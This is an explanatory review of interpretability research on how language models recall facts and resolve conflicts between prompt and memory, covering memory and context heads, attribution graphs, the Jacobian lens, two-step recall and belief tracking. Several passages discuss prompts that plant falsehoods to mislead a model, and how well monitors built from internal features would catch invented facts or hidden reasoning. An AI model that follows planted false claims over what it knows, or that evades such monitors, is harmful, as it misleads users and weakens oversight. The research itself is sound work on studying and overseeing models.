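Quirke used factual questions only as a comparison group, so the study does not show whether heads that recall facts would pass a cross-prompt test. The distinction between same-prompt and cross-prompt tests still matters for the evidence on recall, because causal tracing is a form of same-prompt repair, and Hase and colleagues found that its results barely predicted where an edit would work. A cross-prompt test of the mover heads in the capitals circuit would insert their outputs from a prompt about France's capital into one about France's currency and check whether the model answers "Paris".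 A control prompt about another country's capital would show whether the heads carry this particular fact or only make capital cities more likely answers in general.

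## When the prompt contradicts what the model remembers

If a prompt states the wrong capital for a country, copying and recall lead to different outputs, so researchers can see which one determines the model's answer. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) uses prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" A model answers "London" if it relies on the prompt and "Warsaw" if it relies on its training.

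Neither following the prompt nor relying on memory is always right. A statement in the prompt may correct outdated training data, or it may be a falsehood that someone inserted to mislead the model.

### Memory heads and context heads

Yu and colleagues paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of all the others, which gave about 63,000 prompts. They tested models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families and counted how often each name appears in Pythia's training text. The models gave the remembered answer more often when the country's name was common in that text, and they were less likely to repeat the city stated in the prompt when that city's name was common. Larger models relied on memory more.

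To find the heads behind these choices, they multiplied each attention head's output by the model's output weights for the two cities. The difference between the two results shows which answer the head directly favors. A *memory head* consistently favors the remembered answer, and a *context head* consistently favors the one stated in the prompt.

In Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 heads, multiplying the values of a single memory head by −0.7 raised the share of stated answers from 26 to 86 percent (the paper's abstract gives 88) and lowered the share of remembered answers from 43 to 4 percent. Name frequency then no longer mattered. Strengthening the same head raised the share of remembered answers only to 50 percent.

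A negative multiplier makes the head lower the score of the answer it would normally raise, which is a stronger intervention than silencing it. So the experiment shows that this head supplies much of the support for "Warsaw", as the three-step account of recall would predict for a late attention head. It does not show that the head chooses between prompt and memory. The head's weights mostly promote geographical words, and Yu and colleagues conclude that it handles geographical information rather than truthfulness in general. When they applied the same scaling to CounterFact, which also covers topics such as products and their makers, the model gave fewer answers from the prompt, fewer from memory, and more that matched neither.

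### Heads that switch roles

The head might have failed on CounterFact simply because the facts were different. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, kept the facts the same and changed how the prompt contradicts them. Their dataset, which later researchers call ParaConflict, covers capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, company founders and company headquarters. Each fact comes in three versions:

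- a clean prompt with no false statement
- a short contradiction, which gives Beijing as the capital of France and then asks for the capital
- a supporting paragraph, which adds several fluent sentences about Beijing as the heart of France before asking

Gemma 2B gave the right capital on 94.1 percent of clean prompts, 15.1 percent of prompts with a short contradiction, and 1.1 percent of prompts with a paragraph supporting the contradiction.

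Li and colleagues removed Gemma's heads one at a time and picked the four whose removal most increased the probability of the stated capital on short contradictions. They then removed the same heads on prompts with a supporting paragraph. The table shows how the probability of the stated answer changed.

| Head removed | Short contradiction | Supporting paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
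| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

When the prompt contains only a short contradiction, all four heads act like memory heads, because the model favors the prompt's answer more when they are removed. (The paper's text calls them context heads, which reverses the usual meaning.) When the prompt also includes a supporting paragraph, two of the four act like context heads.

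General damage could explain part of this reversal. With a supporting paragraph, the model is nearly certain of the stated answer, so almost any disruption will lower that answer's probability, as removing nearly any whole layer did. But when Li and colleagues removed head 9.3, the probability of the remembered answer rose by 0.09, about half of what the stated answer lost. Random damage would be unlikely to raise the probability of one particular city that much.

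Another problem was that removing more heads did not always help more. With a supporting paragraph, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though removing each of them alone had helped.

Li and colleagues explain this with a two-layer transformer that has one head per layer. They prove that its second head can do two jobs at once. It can find the stated answer and copy it, or find the subject and write the stored answer. The model gives the remembered answer when

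$$e^{C_2}C_4 > e^{C_1}C_3$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the head attends to the stated answer and to the subject, and $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it writes the answer from each. The first head's job is to mark where the stated answer is. If a researcher removes it, the second head can no longer find that answer and falls back on recall. But the second head also looked like a context head in the intact model, so a researcher who removes every context head removes recall as well.

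The small networks that Makou and colleagues selected used separate components for copying and recall, so a transformer can evidently either separate the two or combine them in one head. When one head does both, "memory head" describes what it does on a given prompt, not a fixed property of the head.

### The same question in other words

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the original study on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families, using all six kinds of fact in ParaConflict. As in the original study, larger models gave the remembered answer more often. This was true for every kind of fact, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.81, though the pattern varied between families. Part of this effect is trivial, because a model can't recall a fact it never learned. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not say who wrote a book even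 on clean prompts. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters usually knew the capitals, so for those facts the prompt did compete with memory.

The frequency effect was less general. It met the study's criteria in 17 of the 31 models and was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the largest Qwen3 models. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rarely mentioned countries well. They also note that their frequency measure, taken from general text, may not match what Qwen3 saw in training. A simpler but incomplete explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it gave the remembered answer at most 2.4 percent of the time in any frequency group, which left almost no room for an effect. The version of the 14B model without post-training gave the remembered answer 21 to 32 percent of the time and also showed no frequency effect.

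Changes that should be irrelevant had large effects. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens of text on plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B's share of stated answers rose from 29 to 93 percent. When they put the plant text before the false statement instead, the share was only 41 percent. This is odd, since one would expect a model to copy a statement more readily when it comes right before the question. The effect was also inconsistent outside Pythia, with the same filler lowering the share by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in one Ministral model. Only a paragraph that supported the false statement changed the share in the same direction in all 31 models.

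The wording of the question mattered even more. After the same false statement, Qwen3-14B almost never gave the remembered capital in the original question-and-answer format, but it did so 95 percent of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The detailed results show this as a swing of 95 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives the largest swing as 80. Swings were 7 to 16 points in GPT-2 models and often above 80 in newer ones. All the prompts were plain text without the formatting that chat models normally receive, so the exact figures may not apply to deployed assistants.

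Small models may not process the false statement as a claim. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed "is London" to "is not London", Pythia-160M still favored London on 97 percent of prompts. In Pythia-12B, the same change lowered the share from 51 to 9 percent. The smallest model's "stated answer" therefore probably reflects copying a nearby city and has little to do with what the prompt claims.

The replication did not test individual heads. But the original memory head came from one template, and the replication shows that rewording the question can reverse a model's preference on that template. Together with the role switching in Gemma, this means a label given to a head on one template may not hold on another, even for a fact as simple as a capital. An overseer who relies on such a label has to test it on the kinds of prompts the model will receive.

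### Restoring control

One reply is that the interventions were too crude. Li and colleagues developed a better intervention called JuICE (Just Run Twice). It first looks for heads that can be strengthened or weakened to help the desired answer in all three versions of the prompt. The model then runs twice on each new prompt. The first run records these heads' outputs, and the second adds a copy of those outputs, scaled by a positive or negative factor, to the same heads. Because the copies come from an undisturbed run, changing an early head can't distort the correction applied to a later one.

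The table shows how often three models gave the correct remembered answer, averaged over the six kinds of fact. The one-run version scales the same heads directly.

| Model | Prompt | Unmodified | One run | Two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Short contradiction | 11.3 | 59.4 | 75.3 |
| Gemma 2B | Supporting paragraph | 0.2 | 52.7 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Short contradiction | 11.0 | 77.4 | 84.2 |
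| Llama 3 8B | Supporting paragraph | 0.4 | 73.7 | 84.7 |
| Phi-2 | Short contradiction | 31.8 | 44.7 | 53.4 |
| Phi-2 | Supporting paragraph | 0.0 | 43.7 | 50.2 |

On clean prompts, the unmodified models scored 78.1, 78.7 and 62.4 percent, so the two-run method brought Gemma close to its normal accuracy and Llama above it. Li and colleagues selected the heads using only four examples about capitals, but the same heads also worked for sports and book authors. With reworded prompts, Llama 3 still reached about 71 percent. The method can also steer models toward the answer stated in the prompt, although those gains were less consistent.

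This use of circuit analysis does carry over, and it works much better than scaling one head. But it works by discarding every head whose effect depends on the version of the prompt, which confirms that such heads are unreliable. Someone also has to decide in advance whether the model should follow the prompt or its memory. The method offers little help to an overseer who wants to know when and why a model will ignore evidence.

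### How a model decides which source to follow

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested whether the wording of a false claim affects how often a model follows it. Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim about 90 percent of the time when it was worded confidently, as in "The grass is definitely purple," and 14 percent of the time when it was worded as a rumor, as in "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple."

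They looked for the cause in prompts where the claim was true, so that nothing conflicted. The average difference between activations for confident and doubtful wordings gave them an "authority" direction $s$ at each layer. In the conflict prompts, they then gave the doubtful version the confident version's value along that direction and left everything else alone:

$$h'_{\text{low}} = h_{\text{low}} + (z_{\text{high}} - z_{\text{low}})\,s, \qquad z = s^{\top}h$$

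They also did the reverse swap, and repeated both swaps at eight layers. The effects of the two swaps added up to 68 percent of the gap between confident and doubtful wordings in Qwen, 56 percent in a Llama model and 30 percent in an OLMo model. Swaps along random directions did almost nothing. A perfect exchange would score 200 percent on this combined measure, so a single swap accounts on average for about a third of the authority effect in Qwen, and less in the other two models.

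A direction learned from color questions transferred poorly to questions about what objects are made of. It closed only 9 percent of the gap in Qwen, compared with 57 percent for a direction learned from the materials questions themselves. When Shih and colleagues instead inserted values from color prompts along the materials direction, the intervention closed 68 percent. Average values worked about as well as individual ones, so little more than "high" or "low" may carry over between the tasks. The model seems to use a similar signal on both tasks but represent it along a different direction for each.

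A probe could easily miss this difference. The authority direction learned on questions about US states separated confident from doubtful prompts almost perfectly on questions about countries, and vice versa. Yet swapping values along that direction at any single layer changed how often the model followed the prompt by less than 4 percentage points. Swapping at several layers might have had a larger effect, but Shih and colleagues did not try it on these questions.

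Choosing between the prompt and memory also seems to involve different heads from recalling a fact. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, identified the eight heads that matter most in Qwen2.5-1.5B when the two conflict. None of them was among the top eight for a matched recall task. Removing the conflict heads reversed the model's preference on 84 percent of conflict prompts but on less than 1 percent of recall prompts. This is good evidence that these heads are specific to conflicts, and many circuits lack such specificity. Removing the recall heads had some effect on conflict prompts, as expected if memory supplies one of the two competing answers.

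Gupta and Gupta trained the model further with several methods, some of which taught it to follow the prompt more. Each trained version they examined kept at least seven of the original eight heads. The most effective method raised the rate of following the prompt from 59 to 96 percent on the kind of question used in training, but only from 56 to 65 percent on CounterFact.

A mechanism may control whether a model uses the prompt at all, before the prompt competes with memory. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found a possible one in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts list sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant remarks and "bar" for complaints, and end with a sentence to label. About 90 heads find the examples that match the new sentence and copy their label. A signal that some label has appeared more than once acts as a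 gate. Without it, these heads mostly attend to the start of the prompt and copy nothing useful. Gao and Gao suggest that such a gate could determine whether a model uses its context, but they did not test it on facts that contradict memory. In the replication, stating the false capital twice instead of once led every Pythia model to prefer it on at least 85 percent of prompts, which would fit their suggestion.

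A single switch between prompt and memory seems unlikely, though. Gao and Gao also swapped real-word labels, so that sentences about animals were labeled "food". Larger Qwen3 base models were better at following the examples rather than the words' usual meanings. But when Fouilhé and colleagues gave models from the same family a false capital, the larger ones tended to follow the prompt less.

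## Two-step recall: from Dallas to Texas to Austin

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model needs the stored facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The word that links them, "Texas", appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If researchers can find the model's representation of Texas and change the answer by replacing it, circuit analysis has carried over to stored knowledge in at least one useful sense. Researchers at Anthropic have done this with two methods.

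### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method, the *attribution graph*. This diagram shows the features that led a model to one output on one prompt, with arrows for their effects on each other.

To build one, the researchers first train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network that approximates the model's MLP layers using sparse features instead of neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

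The replacement model would be a poor guide to the original if its output differed half the time, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the transcoder misses. The corrected version always gives the original's output because the error nodes make up the difference, so matching outputs don't show that the two models work in the same way. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, but they indicate how much the features leave unexplained.

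With attention fixed, the direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active the source is, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. A feature's total input is the sum of the arrows leading into it. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the weak ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80 percent of the explained behavior. They then manually group features with related meanings.

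The procedure works the same way on both kinds of task. Ameisen and colleagues first demonstrated it on a self-contained task, completing the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. The graph had a path from each of the last three words to features that promote its initial. They then traced "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One path led from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another from the name to basketball, much as in the additive account by Chughtai and colleagues. Suppressing the start of either path greatly lowered the score of "basketball" but had less effect on the other path.

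### The unspoken state

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate a group of features that promotes the names of capitals in general. The "Texas" features and this group then both raise the score of "Austin".

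The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Claude itself. They chose the feature labels and groups before measuring the results. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and Claude answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the "Texas" features largely unchanged, and Claude no longer named a capital.

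In the most convincing test, the experimenters built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Features taken from one prompt therefore had the same effect in another, which is a much stronger result than restoring a value on the prompt it came from. The model also had to supply California's capital, which the experimenters had not inserted.

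Swapping in features for places other than US states sometimes required a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt.

The graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Austin" through "Texas", but it also has direct connections between the two cities, as one would expect if the model had often seen them mentioned together. Two-step recall and a memorized shortcut therefore both operate on this prompt, and a correct answer alone doesn't show which one produced it.

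### Recognizing a name

The same study examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku avoids answering when it lacks a fact. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it can't find a record of such a person. Given a sentence about Batkin to complete, without the chat format, it answers "Pickleball". A network trained to continue text naturally guesses, so something learned in later training must prevent it from guessing.

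Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format itself activates, so declining to answer seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names add to this signal. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features that represent known people and known answers suppress both groups, and the model outputs "Basketball".

Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes made the model express uncertainty. But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the Jordan question. The successful interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

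This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a person but doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they held back the default refusal. When the experimenters suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, none of these features were active and the model declined without intervention.

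Independent work supports the central finding. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Ferrando and colleagues had already used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities, and shown that these features affect whether a model judges that it can answer. The Claude study adds the connections between these features and the default refusal. Nanda and colleagues had also seen a difference between known and unknown names in Pythia's first few MLP layers, though they did not connect it to refusals.

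An overseer could use this part of the work to monitor for cases in which a name is familiar to the model but little about the requested fact is active. The Karpathy example illustrates such a case, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often the monitor would catch an invented fact or raise a false alarm.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas result therefore establishes that two-step recall happens but leaves its frequency unknown.

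Because the method copies attention patterns from the original model, a graph can show what an attention head moved but not why the head attended where it did. The indirect object study explained this for a copying task by tracing how the S-inhibition heads change where the name mover heads attend, so in this respect the older method explains more about such a task than the newer one.

For stored knowledge, the larger gap is that the graph doesn't show how the model's weights store the fact. An arrow from "Texas" to "Austin" shows only that one concept promotes the other. Much of the lookup appears to happen in the MLP neurons, which the transcoder has replaced. The transcoder was trained to reproduce those neurons' combined output, so the graph shows the lookup's input and result but not how the neurons get from one to the other.

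The Michael Jordan graph illustrates this gap. Ameisen and colleagues put everything that supplies information about Jordan into one group. The group includes a feature in layer 1 that already responds to the full name, features for other celebrities, and a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". They describe the mechanisms involved as complex. The lookup that Nanda and colleagues tried to explain remains unexplained.

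### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's second method, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the method in July 2026. It does not require a transcoder.

Suppose a researcher slightly changes the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The final-layer vectors at that position and all later ones will change too. A table called a Jacobian matrix records how much each number in a final vector changes for a small change in each number of the original. The lens averages these tables over positions and over 1,000 ordinary texts:

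$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{average}_{\text{texts},\; s \ge t}\; \frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $z_s$ is the final-layer vector at position $s$, which is either $t$ itself or a later position.

To read an internal state, the researcher multiplies it by this average and then applies the model's usual final steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

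Here "norm" rescales the vector, $W_U$ converts it into a score for each word in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which give a ranked list of words. Averaging over texts matters because a single text would mix the model's general tendency to mention a concept with effects specific to that text.

An older method, the *logit lens*, skips $J_\ell$ and applies the final steps directly to the intermediate state. This works well in late layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones, which represent information differently. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compared the two methods on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens showed "Spiders" from layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

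The lens works poorly on concepts that have no single-token name, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of a model. This seriously limits its use for studying recall, because models appear to look up many facts about a subject in the early layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that most of the signal comes from a small share of position pairs, and proposed discarding the rest as noise. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that, in several open models, the lens was better than other linear methods at picking out information that changes slowly and affects the output. The lens may therefore be more likely to miss an intermediate answer that appears only briefly.

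### Swapping a spider for an ant

Reading "spider" doesn't show that the model uses it. The Anthropic researchers tested this by exchanging one concept for another. Each word has its own direction at each layer, given by a row of $W_U J_\ell$. With the directions for the two words as the columns of a matrix $V$, the swap is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{\dagger}h$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ of $V$ extracts the two numbers in $c$ from $h$. They measure how strongly each word is present, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. Everything in $h$ outside the two word directions stays the same. On a prompt asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing "spider" with "ant" in this way changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

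Across 50 two-step factual prompts, swaps like this made the matching new answer rank first in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is much broader evidence than a few selected graphs, although 30 percent of swaps failed even on Sonnet and Opus.

The swap might have worked only because the direction for "ant" also contained a little of "6", in which case the experimenters would have inserted the answer along with the animal. To check, they swapped the intermediate concept and the answer separately at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the median case, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

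Claude can also look up several facts from one shared representation of a country. Replacing its representation of France with that of China changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. In a wider test on countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, and most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present. The swaps still don't show where Claude stores the link between China and Beijing.

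The lens can read only a small part of a model's activity. About 25 word directions are active at once in the middle layers, and together they account for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations. *J-Space* points out that this share of the variance is not the same as 10 percent of the model's dimensions or of its information.

To measure how much this small part matters, the researchers built a separate probe for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They split each probe into a readable part, which held roughly 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and a remainder. They repeated the swaps on 90 prompts.

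| What the swap exchanged | New answer came first (percent of trials) |
|---|---|
| The words' lens directions | 60 |
| Readable part of the probe | 61 |
| Remainder of the probe | 28 |
| Remainder, with the readable part held at its original value | 6 |

The readable part evidently has most of the influence on the second step. Even the remainder seems to work mainly by changing the readable part in later layers. This is encouraging for monitoring silent reasoning, and Anthropic has also used the lens to audit misaligned models. But the finding applies to concepts the researchers already knew to look for, in questions chosen because they have a clear intermediate step.

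Simple recall may not depend on these directions in the same way. The researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the heaviest version of this test, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero, while scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, hardly changed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore includes simple factual recall among the abilities that don't need the readable part.

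That seems too strong, because scores on TriviaQA, where the model answers trivia questions in its own words, fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. MMLU also tests stored knowledge, but it lists the possible answers, so the model only has to recognize the right one. Producing a fact may depend more on the readable part than recognizing it does.

### When the second step fails

Models can often recall both facts separately and still get the two-step question wrong. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found 1,029 two-step questions for which Llama 3 8B answered each step correctly on its own. The model got 420 of these two-step questions wrong.

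One explanation is that the model completes the first step too late. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" in six models from the Llama and Pythia families. To read an internal state, they inserted it into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe what it represents. In questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the intermediate answer (here, "John Lennon") first became readable at layer 8.9 on average, at the end of the phrase describing it ("the performer of Imagine"). The final answer became readable at the last position of the question, at layer 13.5 on average. In questions the model got wrong, these averages were 11.9 and 17.2.

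Each lookup can use only the layers after the one where its input becomes available. If "John Lennon" appears only in a late layer, the remaining layers may lack the fact about his spouse, even though earlier layers contain it. To test this, Biran and colleagues ran the prompt again and put a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that it passed through the layers in between again. This *back-patching* corrected between 32 and 66 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position.

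Those figures are generous because they count a question as corrected if any pair of layers works. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs, and nobody knows in advance which one will help. The timing evidence is less consistent than the title suggests. The first step finished later on wrong answers in four of the six models but slightly earlier in the other two, so late timing probably explains only some failures.

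Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, give a more specific reason why later layers may lack a fact. They trained an eight-layer transformer on artificial facts, showing it every fact on its own but only some as part of two-step questions. On new two-step questions, the model eventually reached perfect accuracy when both facts had appeared in two-step questions during training. Accuracy also improved when only the second fact had, but it stayed near chance when the model had seen the second fact only on its own.

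Zhang and colleagues propose that when a question needs only one fact, the lower layers do the whole lookup, so the upper layers only learn to pass on the result. In a two-step question, the upper layers would then receive "Texas" instead of "Austin" without having learned to do the lookup themselves. As support, they found that the upper layers applied a nearly linear transformation to single facts but not to two-step questions. When they made the upper and lower halves of the network share weights, the model could combine facts it had only seen separately.

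This suggests that a model may need the link between Texas and Austin in two places: in early layers for prompts that contain "Texas", and in later layers for prompts where the model has to infer it. An overseer who finds and edits only one might change the answer to the direct question but not to the two-step one. Experiments on larger models are consistent with this difficulty in two-step recall. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with up to 8 billion parameters retrieved a single birth year almost perfectly, but most were close to guessing when the question added another step.

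The order of steps also becomes less clear in longer chains. Liu and colleagues found the expected order in two-step questions, but on four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6. They propose that early layers recall many associated facts at once and later attention layers select among them. A readable answer could be an early candidate instead of the result of a completed chain, so the sequence in the Dallas graph may not be typical of harder questions.

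Larger models have improved at two-step recall without written reasoning. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions designed to prevent shortcuts, such as which element's atomic number equals the number of representatives Colorado has in Congress. The models had to answer immediately. GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent. The Gemini result is less certain because Greenblatt could not fully rule out that the model reasoned in hidden text before answering.

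For Gemini, 14 of those 60 points came from adding the numbers 1 to 300 after the question. This filler gives the model more positions to work at but no more layers, so a shortage of layers can't be the only obstacle.

Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 questions with the same kind of chain, but put tables of all the necessary facts in the prompt, so the model only had to find them in the text. When the question and tables were repeated, it answered every two-step and three-step question correctly. From memory, it did worse than Opus 4, which got 31 percent of two-step questions and 7 percent of three-step questions right.

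## Tracking characters' beliefs in short stories

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how three large models answer questions about what a character in a story believes. The subject matters to overseers, who would like to know what a model believes. But the task is self-contained, because the story supplies everything the model needs for the answer, so the circuit is not a large step from copying tasks toward stored knowledge.

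### Bob, Carla and two drinks

Psychologists test children's understanding of other minds with short stories. In one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Prakash and colleagues needed stories in which they could change one element without spoiling the rest, so they wrote their own, called CausalToM ("ToM" stands for theory of mind).

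In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. According to the prompt, characters have beliefs only about actions they performed or saw, and the model should otherwise answer "unknown". So Bob believes the bottle contains beer, but the right answer to what he believes the cup contains is "unknown". In a second version, Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his, so he also believes the cup contains coffee.

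Nobody in these stories changes a drink after pouring it, so a character can lack a belief but can't hold a false one. This makes the task easier than the Sally and Anne story, but many models still fail it. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was right 95 percent of the time without the observation sentences and 92 percent with them, while the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family scored only 35 and 8.5 percent.

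### Addresses, pointers and payloads

The model finds the answer through what Prakash and colleagues call a *lookback*. It copies a piece of reference information to two places, much as a cloakroom puts one copy of a number on the coat and gives the other to the customer. One copy, the *address*, sits at an earlier word next to a *payload*, information that may be needed later. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later position, where an attention head forms a query from it and matches that query to a key formed from the address. The head then retrieves the payload.

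The reference information consists of *ordering IDs*, internal labels that mark a character, container or drink as the first or second of its kind. To answer what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model performs two lookbacks:

1. In the *binding lookback*, the address at the word "beer" combines the labels for Bob and the bottle ("first character, first container"). The question supplies a matching pointer. The payload is the label "first drink", not yet the word "beer".
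2. In the *answer lookback*, "first drink" becomes the pointer. It matches the same label at "beer", and this time the payload is the word itself.

A model that reads from left to right processes the story before it sees the question. Prakash and colleagues suggest that it stores information under addresses so that it can answer many possible questions. The signal that steers the name movers in the indirect object circuit also depended mostly on order.

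### An answer from neither run

The strongest evidence for the answer lookback comes from an experiment with two stories. In the original, the right answer is "coffee", the second drink. The other story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so the answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink. The researchers ran the model on both stories and copied the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, from the run on the other story into the run on the original.

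Copying a value from after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, so the last position already held the word by then. Copying a value from layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but was not the answer in either run. The copied value must have carried something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was reading. The attention heads in Quirke's study failed this kind of cross-prompt test.

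Further experiments located the other steps. Each used 80 pairs of stories for which the model answered correctly. The table gives the results for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

| Layers | Position in the text | What the experiments found there |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and containers | Their ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | Drinks | The address and payload of the binding lookback |
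| 34–52 | Last position | The pointer to the right drink |
| 52–56 | Last position | The answer lookback |
| After 56 | Last position | The drink itself |

Swapping the ordering IDs of the characters and containers should change the address and the pointer together, so they would still match and the answer would stay the same. One of these experiments made this swap, and the answer did stay the same. When the researchers held the values at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the model named the other drink.

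The model seems to use a third lookback to process sentences about who can observe whom. Prakash and colleagues took a story in which the character could not see the other's action and inserted values from a story in which the character could. Inserting them at the observation sentences changed the answer when the values came from layers 10 to 23. Inserting them at the question worked only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither insertion worked alone, but doing both together did, as expected if an address and a pointer have to match. The researchers think this lookback fetches the ordering ID of the observed character, but they could not establish this because the stories had only two characters.

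### Other models and longer stories

The same experiments gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Prakash and colleagues also tried BigToM, an existing collection of more natural stories that includes false beliefs. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the pointer appeared at layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59, close to the original ranges. They call this evidence preliminary because they could not run all the experiments on BigToM's stories.

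The steps matched, but the directions in activation space that carried the pointer differed considerably between the two collections. Shih and colleagues found the same difference in their authority signal. A monitor built from directions found in restaurant stories might therefore miss the same process in other stories.

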